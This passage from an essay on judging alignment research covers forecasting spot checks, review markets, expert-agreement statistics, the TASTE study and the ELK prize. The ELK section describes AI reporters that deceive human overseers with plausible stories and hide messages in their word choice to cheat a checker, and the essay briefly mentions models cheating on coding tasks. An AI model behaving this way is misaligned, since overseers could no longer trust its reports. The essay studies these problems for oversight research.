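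The organisers estimate that the forecasts cost 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly. According to a companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a dollar spent on forecasters bought 72 or 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied a little under 90% as much information per claim as her own research did. Extending the scheme to a hundred claims would save her time but not money, since the organisers would have to raise the rewards as the share of checked claims fell. The scheme could still suit alignment, where a funder may be unable to buy more of a particular expert's time at any price. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a much smaller group might have done nearly as well.

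The organisers call the project an exploration and changed several things along the way, including doubling the payments after seeing the results. Eight of ten claims were checked, so they didn't test whether people keep trying when a check is unlikely. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources before deciding, which may have pulled her conclusions towards theirs. She was researching history, so forecasters could predict her conclusions partly by looking up the same facts in documents. Someone predicting an alignment researcher has fewer facts to look up and more reason to study the researcher.

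### A vote a year later

The forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish, holds an annual review of posts that are at least a year old. Members nominate posts for a couple of weeks, write reviews for a month and vote for two weeks. About 50 posts win. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that members had written 4,826 posts that year. They nominated 671 of them, and 196 received at least one review. Of the 363 voters, 135 cast six or more votes.

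The forum also uses prediction markets to forecast which posts will win. When a post reaches a score of 100 from readers' votes, a program opens a market for it on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money. Each market opens at 14%, the base rate, since roughly 360 posts from 2024 passed 100 and about 50 could win. The forum doesn't need to sample because the vote that picks the winners settles every market.

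Many of the markets attract no traders, so their price stays at 14%. The market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, about a survey of technical AI safety work, stood at 24% after one person traded. Among about 40 of the busier markets, the number of traders ranged from 2 to 39 and the latest prices from 2% to 95%, so traders are willing to move prices far from the base rate.

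Nobody seems to have published a study of how accurate these prices are. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* checked the site more broadly, but it excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. This removed about a third of all markets, and it would remove many of the review markets too. A fair test would compare prices from several months before the vote with a constant forecast of 14% for every post, which has an average quadratic penalty of about 0.12. Counting correct predictions would be misleading, because someone who predicts that every post will lose is right 86% of the time.

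Even an accurate market would forecast what voters like, not whether an argument is correct. For example, one regular bettor sensibly advises others to bet against fundraising appeals, obituaries and April Fools' jokes, which many readers like but few would vote for a year later.

Some researchers doubt that the vote is a good standard for alignment work. *Review AI Alignment posts* invited people to treat the 2021 review of 88 nominated alignment posts as a trial for a proper review process. One researcher replied that reviewers would need to reason better than the authors and probably wouldn't. He or she also expected reviews to mostly repeat old disagreements about which work is worth doing. Another answered that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. The first researcher accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems.

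### Funding by predicted approval

One suggestion in an online discussion of alignment funding applies spot checks to grant proposals. It responds to a complaint by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the field can't recognise good research unless he reads it, which doesn't scale. For each proposal, a funder would open a market on whether Yudkowsky or another named researcher, such as Nate Soares or John Wentworth, would approve of it. The funder would then fund the proposals with the highest prices. The judge would evaluate a random subset of the proposals, which would settle those markets, and traders in the others would get their money back. The fewer proposals the judge reads, the more the funder would multiply traders' stakes, to make up for the refunds.

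Betting on a funder's taste has a precedent. *Forum ranking system prototype* describes markets on the entries to a contest the foundation Open Philanthropy ran to find new causes.

One of the three main objections to the proposal was that these judges had recently spent very little time assessing research, and the markets couldn't settle without their verdicts. Its proposer replied that the judges avoid reviewing because a single review changes so little, and that the proposal would fix this.

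Another was that public traders would add little, and that grantmakers who already know the field should make the forecasts. They could practise on finished research and get feedback in much less than a year. This seems right for a small field, because it keeps the random checks that provide the incentive and drops the market, which needs traders who may not exist.

The last objection was that funders lack good proposals more than they lack good ways to choose among them. The reply was that nobody writes proposals to please these judges because nobody pays for them, and that people would write them if there were money. They probably would, but the money would also reward applicants for learning the judge's vocabulary and favourite problems. Forecasters would predict that the judge would approve such proposals, and his checks would confirm their forecasts.

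A related suggestion was to forecast what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, will think of the research in five years. Someone asked whose opinion that would be, since most of the institute's older researchers had left. A forecaster would then have to predict who the institute will hire as well as what it will think.

### When a slower verdict is worth waiting for

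Predicting a judge's verdict differs most clearly from predicting the truth when a forecaster knows something the judge will miss. Suppose Ana is sure that a proposal has a fatal flaw. She thinks a one-day evaluation has a 30% chance of finding it and a month-long evaluation has an 80% chance. Under a proper scoring rule, her best forecast of approval is 70% for the one-day evaluation and 20% for the month-long one. The funder would therefore learn of her concern only if he had promised the month-long evaluation.

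With 20 working days of the evaluator's time and forty proposals, he could have twenty checked for a day each, four for a week each or one for a month. If he scales the payments inversely with the chance that a proposal is checked, the expected reward for predicting the verdict is the same in all three cases. Longer checks make reviewers' pay riskier, but they reward reviewers for predicting a better verdict. So he should have fewer proposals checked more deeply, up to the limit of his reviewers' tolerance for risk. Checking one proposal for a month is probably too risky, since almost all of a reviewer's pay would depend on it.

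Waiting helps because it brings evidence that no amount of earlier study could have produced. A year after publication, a judge may know whether other teams reproduced a result and whether the method still worked on a new generation of models. But the judge also knows which ideas became popular, and may mistake popularity for merit. In the discussion of alignment reviews, one participant suggested that detailed criticism is most useful soon after publication and big-picture assessment about two years later. A funder could check the technical claims right away and assess later whether the approach led to useful results.

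The companion post on the 2019 experiment suggests asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of the judge. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't. No payment depends on the stated belief, so the funder shouldn't treat it as a verdict, but could use it to add proposals to the deeper checks. The post also warns about averages, with the example of a venture capitalist whose forecasters always predict that he won't invest. They are right 99 times in 100, and the one they get wrong is worth more than all the others. An alignment funder looking for rare sound proposals has the same problem, and could deliberately sample some proposals that forecasters expect the judge to reject.

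The funder can also test whether his forecasters predict more than the evaluator's first impression. The evaluator would record one verdict after a day and another after a week, and the funder would check whether reviewers who disagreed with the early verdict had predicted the change. Van Nostrand did something similar on a small scale when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and found little reason to revise her answers. That shows she was consistent, which for a historical claim is some evidence that she was right. An alignment researcher with a firm view of which approaches can work would probably be just as consistent, even if that view were wrong.

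## Measuring expertise without an answer key

The quality of a spot check depends on the competence of the person who carries it out, and the payments described so far don't help the funder choose that person. Ana may report her views honestly and still be a poor judge. She has no track record on unresolvable questions, so the funder has to find some other sign of competence.

### How a novice can choose between experts

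In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who can't judge a subject can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of them (including their credentials), their interests, and their track records.

The funder can't assess most premises in a technical argument. But he may notice that Ana answers every objection Ben raises, while Ben leaves hers unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that she knows more. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, because people can learn to sound informed.

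Counting supporters is less useful than it looks. Suppose Ben endorses 80% of the proposals that Ana endorses, whether or not they are sound. His endorsement then adds nothing to hers, even though he doesn't follow her blindly. It counts as further evidence only if

$$P(\text{Ben endorses}\mid \text{Ana endorses, sound}) > P(\text{Ben endorses}\mid \text{Ana endorses, unsound})$$

In the 1-in-10 example, these probabilities are 80% and 30%, so Ben's endorsement raises the chance that the proposal is sound from 23% to 44%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that judging a view by how many experts hold it is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A large following could be informative if, for instance, people are good at choosing whom to follow.

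An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer-drug studies, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A funder of alignment research can similarly discount a researcher's praise for her own laboratory's method, but will find it harder to notice a bias the whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract money.

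Track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. A novice can therefore identify experts who repeatedly get such things right, and extend some trust to the people these experts train or recommend. In alignment, novices have no proven experts to start from, because nobody has a verified record of judging which methods work on superhuman systems.

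### When it takes an expert to recognise one

Some subjects may never produce a result that outsiders can see. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, contrasts them with car repair, where the owner can tell whether the car starts. Most people can't judge particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors run, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. A "cognitive island" is a subject that outsiders can't test either directly or through another subject. On such an island, only people with some of the skill can recognise it in others. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as the most likely examples.

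Outsiders can check whether an alignment researcher's code runs and whether other teams reproduce her experiments. But they can't yet check whether her method would work on a superhuman system, because nothing they can observe so far depends on the answer.

Some philosophers conclude that expert advice on an island is useless, because novices can't identify experts and experts don't need advice. Nguyen replies that most people who need advice are somewhere in between. A funder who knows the field moderately well may find that Ana keeps raising objections he hadn't considered, and that he usually changes his mind after working through them. That gives him a reason to think she is a better judge than he is, which he couldn't get by counting how often they agree.

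But this works only if his judgment is roughly sound. If he is attracted to a bad research programme, the advisers who defend it best will seem most insightful to him and will make him more confident in it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. In computer models that Nguyen cites, giving everyone an equal hearing helped only if confident people tended to be right.

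A funder also can't settle a dispute between two schools by finding an expert both accept, because each school will rank experts by its own standards. Nguyen thinks this problem can't be solved on a true island. Statistical measures at least let the funder compare reviewers without judging any proposal himself.

### Whether a reviewer agrees with herself

Weiss and Shanteau proposed one such measure in 2003. They reasoned that a competent judge gives different ratings to different cases, and similar ratings to the same case when she sees it again. Their index is a ratio:

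$$\frac{\text{variation between ratings of different cases}}{\text{variation between repeated ratings of the same case}}$$

Suppose three reviewers rate four proposals from 0 to 100. Months later, the funder rewords the proposals to make them harder to recognise, and the reviewers rate them again. Proposals 1 and 3 include an experiment on a current model.

| Reviewer | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 | Index |
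|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70, 60 | 40, 50 | 30, 20 | 60, 70 | 15 |
| Ben | 78, 82 | 18, 22 | 82, 78 | 22, 18 | 300 |
| Chloe | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 0 |

The numerator is the variance of a reviewer's average ratings for the four proposals, doubled because she rated each proposal twice. The denominator is the variance within each pair of ratings, averaged across the proposals. Chloe scores zero because her average rating is the same for every proposal.

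Researchers have tested the index on tasks with known answers. In one, 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from several distances. The index used only how far each ball travelled, not where the target was. Even so, its ranking of the golfers correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. For putting, closeness to the group's average performance was a better guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89.

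Golfers and students were trying to hit the right target, but reviewers may not be. In the table, Ben scores 20 times as high as Ana because he looks only for an experiment, which is easy to do consistently. A consistent error doesn't lower the score, because neither part of the ratio involves the right answer. If Ana subtracted all her ratings from 100, she would recommend the opposite proposals and still score 15. The index is therefore better for excluding reviewers like Chloe than for choosing between Ana and Ben. It also requires reviewers to judge several proposals and to forget their earlier ratings, which is hard when a proposal takes days to read.

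### Inferring accuracy from agreement

With three or more reviewers, the funder can use how often they agree to estimate how accurate each of them is. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The idea is easiest to follow when the judgments are yes-or-no, each reviewer is as accurate on sound proposals as on unsound ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

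Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two reviewers' chances of being right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

which rearranges to

$$(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)=2A-1$$

One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, but three reviewers provide three rates for three unknowns. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 68% of proposals, Ana and Chloe on 62%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for twice each person's accuracy minus one. Then

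$$ab=0.36,\qquad ac=0.24,\qquad bc=0.12$$

$$a^2=\frac{ab\times ac}{bc}=\frac{0.36\times0.24}{0.12}=0.72$$

So $a$ is about 0.85, which makes $b$ about 0.42 and $c$ about 0.28. The funder has now worked out that Ana is right about 92% of the time, Ben 71% and Chloe 64%, without knowing whether any proposal was sound.

But $a$ could also be −0.85, which makes $b$ and $c$ negative too. Ana would then be right 8% of the time, Ben 29% and Chloe 36%. This mirror solution fits the agreement rates equally well but reverses the ranking. To choose between the solutions, the funder has to assume that his reviewers generally do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for doctors, who often learn later what was wrong with a patient, but on an alignment panel it is part of what the funder wanted to find out. Reviewers could do worse than chance if, for example, the features that make a proposal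 convincing also tend to hide its failures.

The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the agreement rates. Even with a hundred proposals, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If Ben and Chloe happened to agree on 52% of proposals instead of 56%, the formula would put Ana's accuracy at 123%. Shared errors distort the estimates too. If a misconception common to Ana and Ben raised their agreement from 68% to 74%, Ana's estimated accuracy would rise to 99% and Chloe's would fall to 62%.

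Overall accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure. In the 1-in-10 example, careful readers are right 71% of the time, but someone who writes "unpromising" every time is right 90%. If Chloe did that on a panel with two careful readers, the formula would estimate her accuracy at 85% and theirs at 71%. Dawid and Skene's full method can avoid this by estimating error rates separately for sound and unsound proposals, if enough of the other reviewers actually read the proposals.

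### Similarity to other experts

A funder who needs only a ranking can use a simpler measure. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) ranks people by how often they agree with the others on average. In the first example above, that is 65% for Ana, 62% for Ben and 59% for Chloe, which is the right order.

If errors are independent, the expected gap between two members of a panel of $N$ people is

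$$(p_1-p_2)\times\frac{N-2}{N-1}\times(2\bar p-1)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average accuracy of everyone else. The more accurate person has the higher agreement rate as long as the others are right more than half the time. Otherwise, the ranking turns upside down.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the measure on four sets of judgments for which they had the right answers.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
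|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer scans | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Images of skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts of political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Accurate people made similar judgments, while inaccurate people were wrong in many different ways. About 20 to 30 judgments per person were enough to identify strong performers, so a funder could apply the measure to a single round of forty proposals. In simulations, the measure usually worked even when people's judgments were correlated.

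The exceptions matter more for alignment. Similarity was a sign of accuracy on cases that the majority got right, but on cases that it got wrong, people with high similarity were no more accurate than the rest. Kurvers and colleagues point to the surprisingly popular answer as a possible remedy. They also warn that the measure can fail when some subgroups are more alike than others. Suppose six reviewers belong to one school and four to another, and that members of the same school agree 90% of the time while members of different schools agree half the time. Members of the larger school then agree with the other nine reviewers 72% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the smaller school, so they look more expert even if the smaller school is right.

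### Spotting forecasting talent early

Forecasting researchers have looked for signs of skill that don't depend on agreement. The Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters by their rank after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures, including many that an organiser can use without waiting that long. They sort them into five groups, roughly in order of how strongly they are related to skill:

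1. accuracy on questions that have resolved
2. closeness to other people's forecasts, which includes proxy scores and similarity
3. behaviour, such as how often people revise their forecasts and by how much
4. traits that tests can measure, such as reasoning ability and open-mindedness
5. expertise, which covers knowledge of the subject, qualifications and people's ratings of themselves

A funder who chooses reviewers by their CVs is therefore relying on the weakest group of predictors, and could learn more from a test. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence measured before a geopolitical tournament consistently predicted accuracy in it. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) also lists coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities fit together, and a habit of revising beliefs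 in small steps as predictors. It adds that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy.

Coherence is easy to check on an alignment panel. Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal a 30% chance of working. She also says it has a 40% chance if a monitoring tool is reliable and a 10% chance if it isn't, and gives the tool a 20% chance of being reliable. Those last three numbers imply a 16% chance that the proposal works. The funder can tell that she has made a mistake without knowing anything about the proposal, but a reviewer's estimates can be consistent and still all be wrong.

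As with past accuracy, it is unclear how well these signs carry over to unresolvable questions. It makes sense to revise a forecast frequently when relevant news keeps arriving, as it does before an election, but a reviewer who keeps revising her view of superhuman systems may be following her colleagues' opinions instead. Atanasov and Himmelstein also treat expertise and forecasting skill as separate, and an evaluator of alignment proposals needs both.

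Measures based on other people's forecasts can undervalue an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same forecast while the other gives a very different one, perhaps because she has useful information the others lack. Once outcomes are known, an organiser can see how much worse the group's average would have been without her, but until then a measure of agreement ranks her last.

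### Reputation and circular grading

Without any of these measures, a funder can still ask whom alignment researchers respect. One account from within the field compares this respect to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. Researchers praise work they expect to help, and the people who did that work gain standing, so their own praise counts for more. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so all of this praise is based on predictions, including the praise that gave the most respected researchers their standing.

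Suppose two schools of equal size start with equal shares of the vote. Members of the first give 90% of their praise to their own school and 10% to the other, while members of the second give 70% to their own and 30% to the other. If each school's share of the praise becomes its share of the votes in the next round, the first school's share rises from 50% to 60%, then 66%, and eventually settles at 75%. It ends up with three times the influence of its rival because it praised outsiders less, regardless of which school did better research.

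The account describes reputation as perhaps the best system available without direct feedback, as long as people mostly judge the work for themselves. The system gets worse as they defer to one another, which is tempting in a field that grows too fast for anyone to read everything. Newcomers with unusual ideas also suffer because an unknown alignment researcher has to persuade people, whereas an unknown inventor could prove that a flying machine worked by flying it.

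A critic of this account objected that people can examine arguments directly. If everyone in a room multiplies 67 by 23 in their heads, some will get it wrong, but anyone who doubts the majority's answer can ask to see the working, and a correct calculation will convince them no matter who wrote it. The author conceded that reputation might play no part in that case, but doubted that it was a useful model for alignment. The critic replied that it was the central example of what would work in alignment, and that something has gone wrong when reputation dominates.

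The critic is right that a good argument can overcome a bad reputation, but only among people who can follow it. *No Trespassing!*, a more recent philosophy paper, considers it very unpromising for a novice to settle an issue himself when experts disagree, since their training gives them a large advantage.<br>

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that Goldman and his successors assess experts' reliability. A funder can assess both reliability and, to some extent, the arguments themselves by asking each critic to name the exact step she rejects and seeing whether the proposal's author concedes. A critic who repeatedly finds errors that authors admit has a track record of a kind, and it depends less on her standing than praise does. However, this record covers only mistakes that someone can demonstrate, and an assumption that everyone in the field shares will produce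 no concessions.

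## Judging alignment researchers and their proposals

A funder who infers skill from agreement needs reviewers who agree more often than they would by chance. The best data on whether alignment researchers agree that often come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Baig and colleagues were building a test of how well AI models judge safety research, and they needed an answer key made of pairs of proposals where experienced researchers clearly preferred one to the other.

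### How often safety researchers agree

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for four-month projects, three for each of 45 questions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety and had four of them judge each proposal. The judges scored proposals from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and said how confident they were. They had 90 minutes to score every 15 proposals. They then discussed those proposals in pairs for an hour, and each revised their own scores.

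Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, whom that person hadn't talked to. The last column of this table shows the accuracies that the agreement formula from the previous section gives, assuming the two people being compared are equally accurate and make independent errors.

| Judgments | Agreement | Accuracy this would imply |
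|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | no solution |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 71% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% | 87% |

The researchers' first impressions agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion helped only when people said afterwards that they were confident. It seems to have helped more than averaging would, since averaging partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, but there were only about 60 comparisons, so the difference could be luck.

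For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which one person had scored two proposals at least two points apart. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had told judges to ignore.

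### Why 77% agreement isn't 87% accuracy

A funder shouldn't rely on the encouraging figures in the right-hand column. Baig and colleagues compared confident people with everyone in the other pair, confident or not. If those others were right only 62% of the time, even confident people who were always right would have agreed with them on 62% of pairs, but the actual figure was 68%. So the pairs that people felt confident about must have been easier, or the judges must have shared something besides skill.

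After discussion, confident judges made fewer than one in five of the comparisons. On the rest, agreement was below 50%. A funder needs little help with proposals that everyone finds easy to compare, and these data give no reason to think a panel could help much with the others.

The final figure is also less reliable than it looks. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. To stop a few proposals from dominating the test, Baig and colleagues removed some of the pairs that contained them. Removing different pairs would have given agreement anywhere from 70% to 82%. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

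Shared views are a bigger problem. The instructions told judges to look for preferences that an experienced alignment researcher in the area would agree with, and described what one fellowship at Anthropic wanted. That makes sense for building an answer key, but it means judges were partly predicting each other's judgments. They may also have shared a taste for novelty. When five AI models rated which proposal in each pair was more novel, their ratings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, compared with only 0.07 to 0.23 when they rated importance. The models may be poor judges of importance, but a reviewer who knows the literature can also spot novelty much faster than she can work out whether a project would make AI safer.

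Experts can agree for decades on something false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned it only after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. The TASTE study didn't include running any of the proposed projects, so it can't show whether the preferred ones would have produced better research.

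### What a funder could pay for

Peer prediction pays reviewers very little extra for honesty when they agree only 53% of the time. Suppose a funder shows Ana and Ben pairs of proposals in random order and uses the 2005 method with a 100-dollar quadratic payment. Ana earns an average of 36 cents more by naming the proposal she prefers than by naming the other one, and 18 cents more than by guessing. At 68% agreement, those figures rise to about $13 and $6.50, because the reward depends on the square of how far agreement exceeds 50%. The funder can't get the higher figures just by paying only for confident judgments, because reviewers would then claim confidence whenever they expected colleagues to agree.

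Payment could reduce some kinds of disagreement. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Rewarding reviewers more for careful reading might prevent both. But in 23%, the two people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Peer prediction and the truth serum both assume that reviewers start with the same expectations, and a higher payment won't make that true.

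Baig and colleagues also tried an informal blind test. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, hand-picked from 40, in the first round of a real selection meeting for the fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to models being able to write good proposals and partly to the limits of quick human review. We can't separate these two explanations from the meeting's rankings alone.

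### Work that people can test and work they can only argue about

Agreement matters less when people can check a judgment against something else. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual work by what people can check it against. Sometimes they can track a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. In normal science, such as biology, they have to interpret experiments, but new data and mathematical checks keep correcting their interpretations. Conceptual research has neither new data nor mathematical checks to correct it.

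Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on which tests are available, not on how much thought it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A question can also become testable over time. Researchers discussed deceptive AI in theory for years before they had models capable enough for useful experiments on it.

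His examples of conceptual alignment research include defining agency, identifying threats and developing oversight methods that nobody can test yet. He points out that philosophers often agree on which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusions. An alignment panel might likewise recognise good arguments without settling the question. But he notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a funder who asks for expert-level work has to specify which experts.

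All the TASTE proposals were for experimental projects, which should be the easier kind of work to evaluate. But the judges had no results to look at and had to decide which experiments were worth doing, which is largely a conceptual judgment. A funder could ask judges separately whether a project will produce a clear, repeatable result within a year and whether that result would tell anyone much about superhuman systems. The funder can score answers to the first question with a proper scoring rule, but the second may remain unresolvable even after the project succeeds.

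Conceptual work does allow one kind of check. If Ana says an argument has a gap, other people can usually look at the gap and decide whether she is right, but if she says it has none, they have to look for gaps themselves.

### A prize judged by counterexample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, built a contest around such searches in early 2022. The problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI model to reveal what it knows. In the standard example, a model predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond will show. A thief may put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The model can work out that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the video can't. Developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions from what the model knows. They may instead get one that gives whatever answer a person would believe, because both kinds do equally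 well on every example that people can label.

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants described a training method, and the organisers tried to describe a situation in which it would fail. An entrant won at least $5,000 if the method wouldn't fail in any of the counterexamples the organisers had already published, even if it wasn't a working solution. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total.

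One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. The organisers had already published a counterexample, in which a dishonest reporter uses the model's internal state as a random number to choose among stories that a person would find plausible.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. Suppose the thief puts the screen up faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two camera frames. An honest reporter says every time that the diamond is gone. One that imitates a human observer switches from "gone" to "safe" on the first attempt too fast for the camera. The organisers needed a new counterexample to defeat this proposal. The model might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning.

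A prize therefore meant that a proposal had failed in an interesting way, which is better evidence about the entrant than about the method. The organisers warned that some entries without prizes also contained interesting ideas, so the lack of a prize didn't mean that an entry was uninteresting.

The organisers still had to judge whether two counterexamples with the same structure counted as one, and how pessimistic their assumptions could be. For example, some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI. The organisers thought the reporter could always cheat by hiding messages in its choice of words, so proposals that failed this way got only an honourable mention. Others failed only if the reporter could hide messages in invented but plausible details about the world, and those won prizes. The organisers admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different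 standards in the two halves of the contest. But these questions were narrower than whether a method would work, and anyone who disagreed could examine the counterexample.

A funder could pay reviewers to search for counterexamples to conceptual proposals in the same way. Suppose 1 in 10 proposals is sound and a search finds a flaw in 80% of the others. If a search finds nothing, the proposal's chance of being sound rises from 10% to about 36%. The funder has to guess the 80% figure, since there is no way to learn how many flaws the searches missed.

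The entries were also less independent than their number suggests. The organisers said they had underestimated how much proposals would converge, and most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple, who had won a prize for an earlier proposal, estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he had not read a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize money. This follows from the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds across every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the chance of success if it comes second, which averages to a quarter. A funder who counts people with the same idea as independent supporters would miss this kind of influence, and few researchers report it so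 precisely.

### Judging people when the work is hard to judge

The contest was partly meant to find recruits. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the centre worried that good candidates weren't applying because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Other employers and funders also judge the person when they can't fully judge the work. Carlsmith compares this to assessing a string theory textbook by its authors' reputations and its peer review. In alignment, though, reputations come from the circular grading described earlier.

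Newcomers have little reputation, and Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argues that the evidence usually used instead is weak. Reviewers for the first round of Berkeley's AI doctoral programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. A work trial covers a few hours. First impressions at conferences depend on charm, status and the senior researcher's mood. Even poor performance in a job may reflect a bad manager or the wrong role, and people's self-assessments are often worse than simple rules of thumb.

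Chan's own history fits the argument. In 2015 a workshop organiser told him he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI later rejected him twice without an interview. He went on to work at two alignment organisations and contributed to at least five papers in the year before he wrote the post. Beth Barnes, who by then was running the evaluations project that later became METR, told him that managers had twice chosen not to keep working with her.

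These are stories about people who succeeded, so they can't show how often a rejection is right. Screening can also be useful to a funder even when a rejection is weak evidence about any one applicant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would become excellent researchers, and a quick screening accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The funder accepts 340 people, of whom 21% would become excellent, about twice the original share, but rejects 30 of the 100 who would. Chan's advice to keep applying makes sense for those 30, and it makes sense for the funder to let people apply again.

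Scores from a review panel are not obviously better. Before discussion, the ten TASTE judges agreed with members of the other pair between 45% and 61% of the time. Each judge had 12 to 53 comparisons, so chance alone would produce at least that much spread if all ten were equally good. If a funder ranked them by how often they agreed with their colleagues, the ranking would mostly reflect chance. Similarity was a better guide in Kurvers and colleagues' data, where people agreed much more often than they would by chance.

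A newcomer may also score low because of their topic. Some senior researchers think that much of their colleagues' work is useless or harmful, and may mark down anyone who does it. It helps to judge beginners on skills that most approaches need, such as designing a fair experiment, rather than on their topic, but this takes time. A commenter on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* wrote in late 2024 that more people were trying to enter the field while more mentors had moved into research themselves, so newcomers were left to be judged by systems and rules of thumb.

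### Asking developers how dangerous their models are

Judges are harder to use when they have a stake in the answer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) offers the most ambitious plan for dealing with this. After a large enough disaster, nobody could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make developers careful enough. Trout would have the government act as insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and using the Bayesian truth serum to set their pay.

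Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, but every developer wants a low fee. Suppose 200 people answer the survey, their average estimate of the risk is 1%, and a developer's fee is $500 million and proportional to that average. By answering zero instead of 1%, the developer would save $2.5 million. In the earlier truth serum example, honesty was worth 0.14 to 0.26 points. For an incentive of that size to outweigh the saving, the government would have to pay roughly $10 million to $18 million a point.

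Trout accepts that payments might have to be very large, and suggests instead leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. The developer would then have no direct reason to understate the risk, but it would have a reason to exaggerate, because its answer would still affect its rivals' fees. Trout sees this as a useful obstacle to collusion, since any developer that broke an agreement to give low estimates would raise its competitors' costs, but it doesn't give developers a reason to be honest. Using each developer's answer only for questions that don't affect anybody's fee would remove the temptations to understate and to exaggerate, but it would also remove most of the reason for asking developers.

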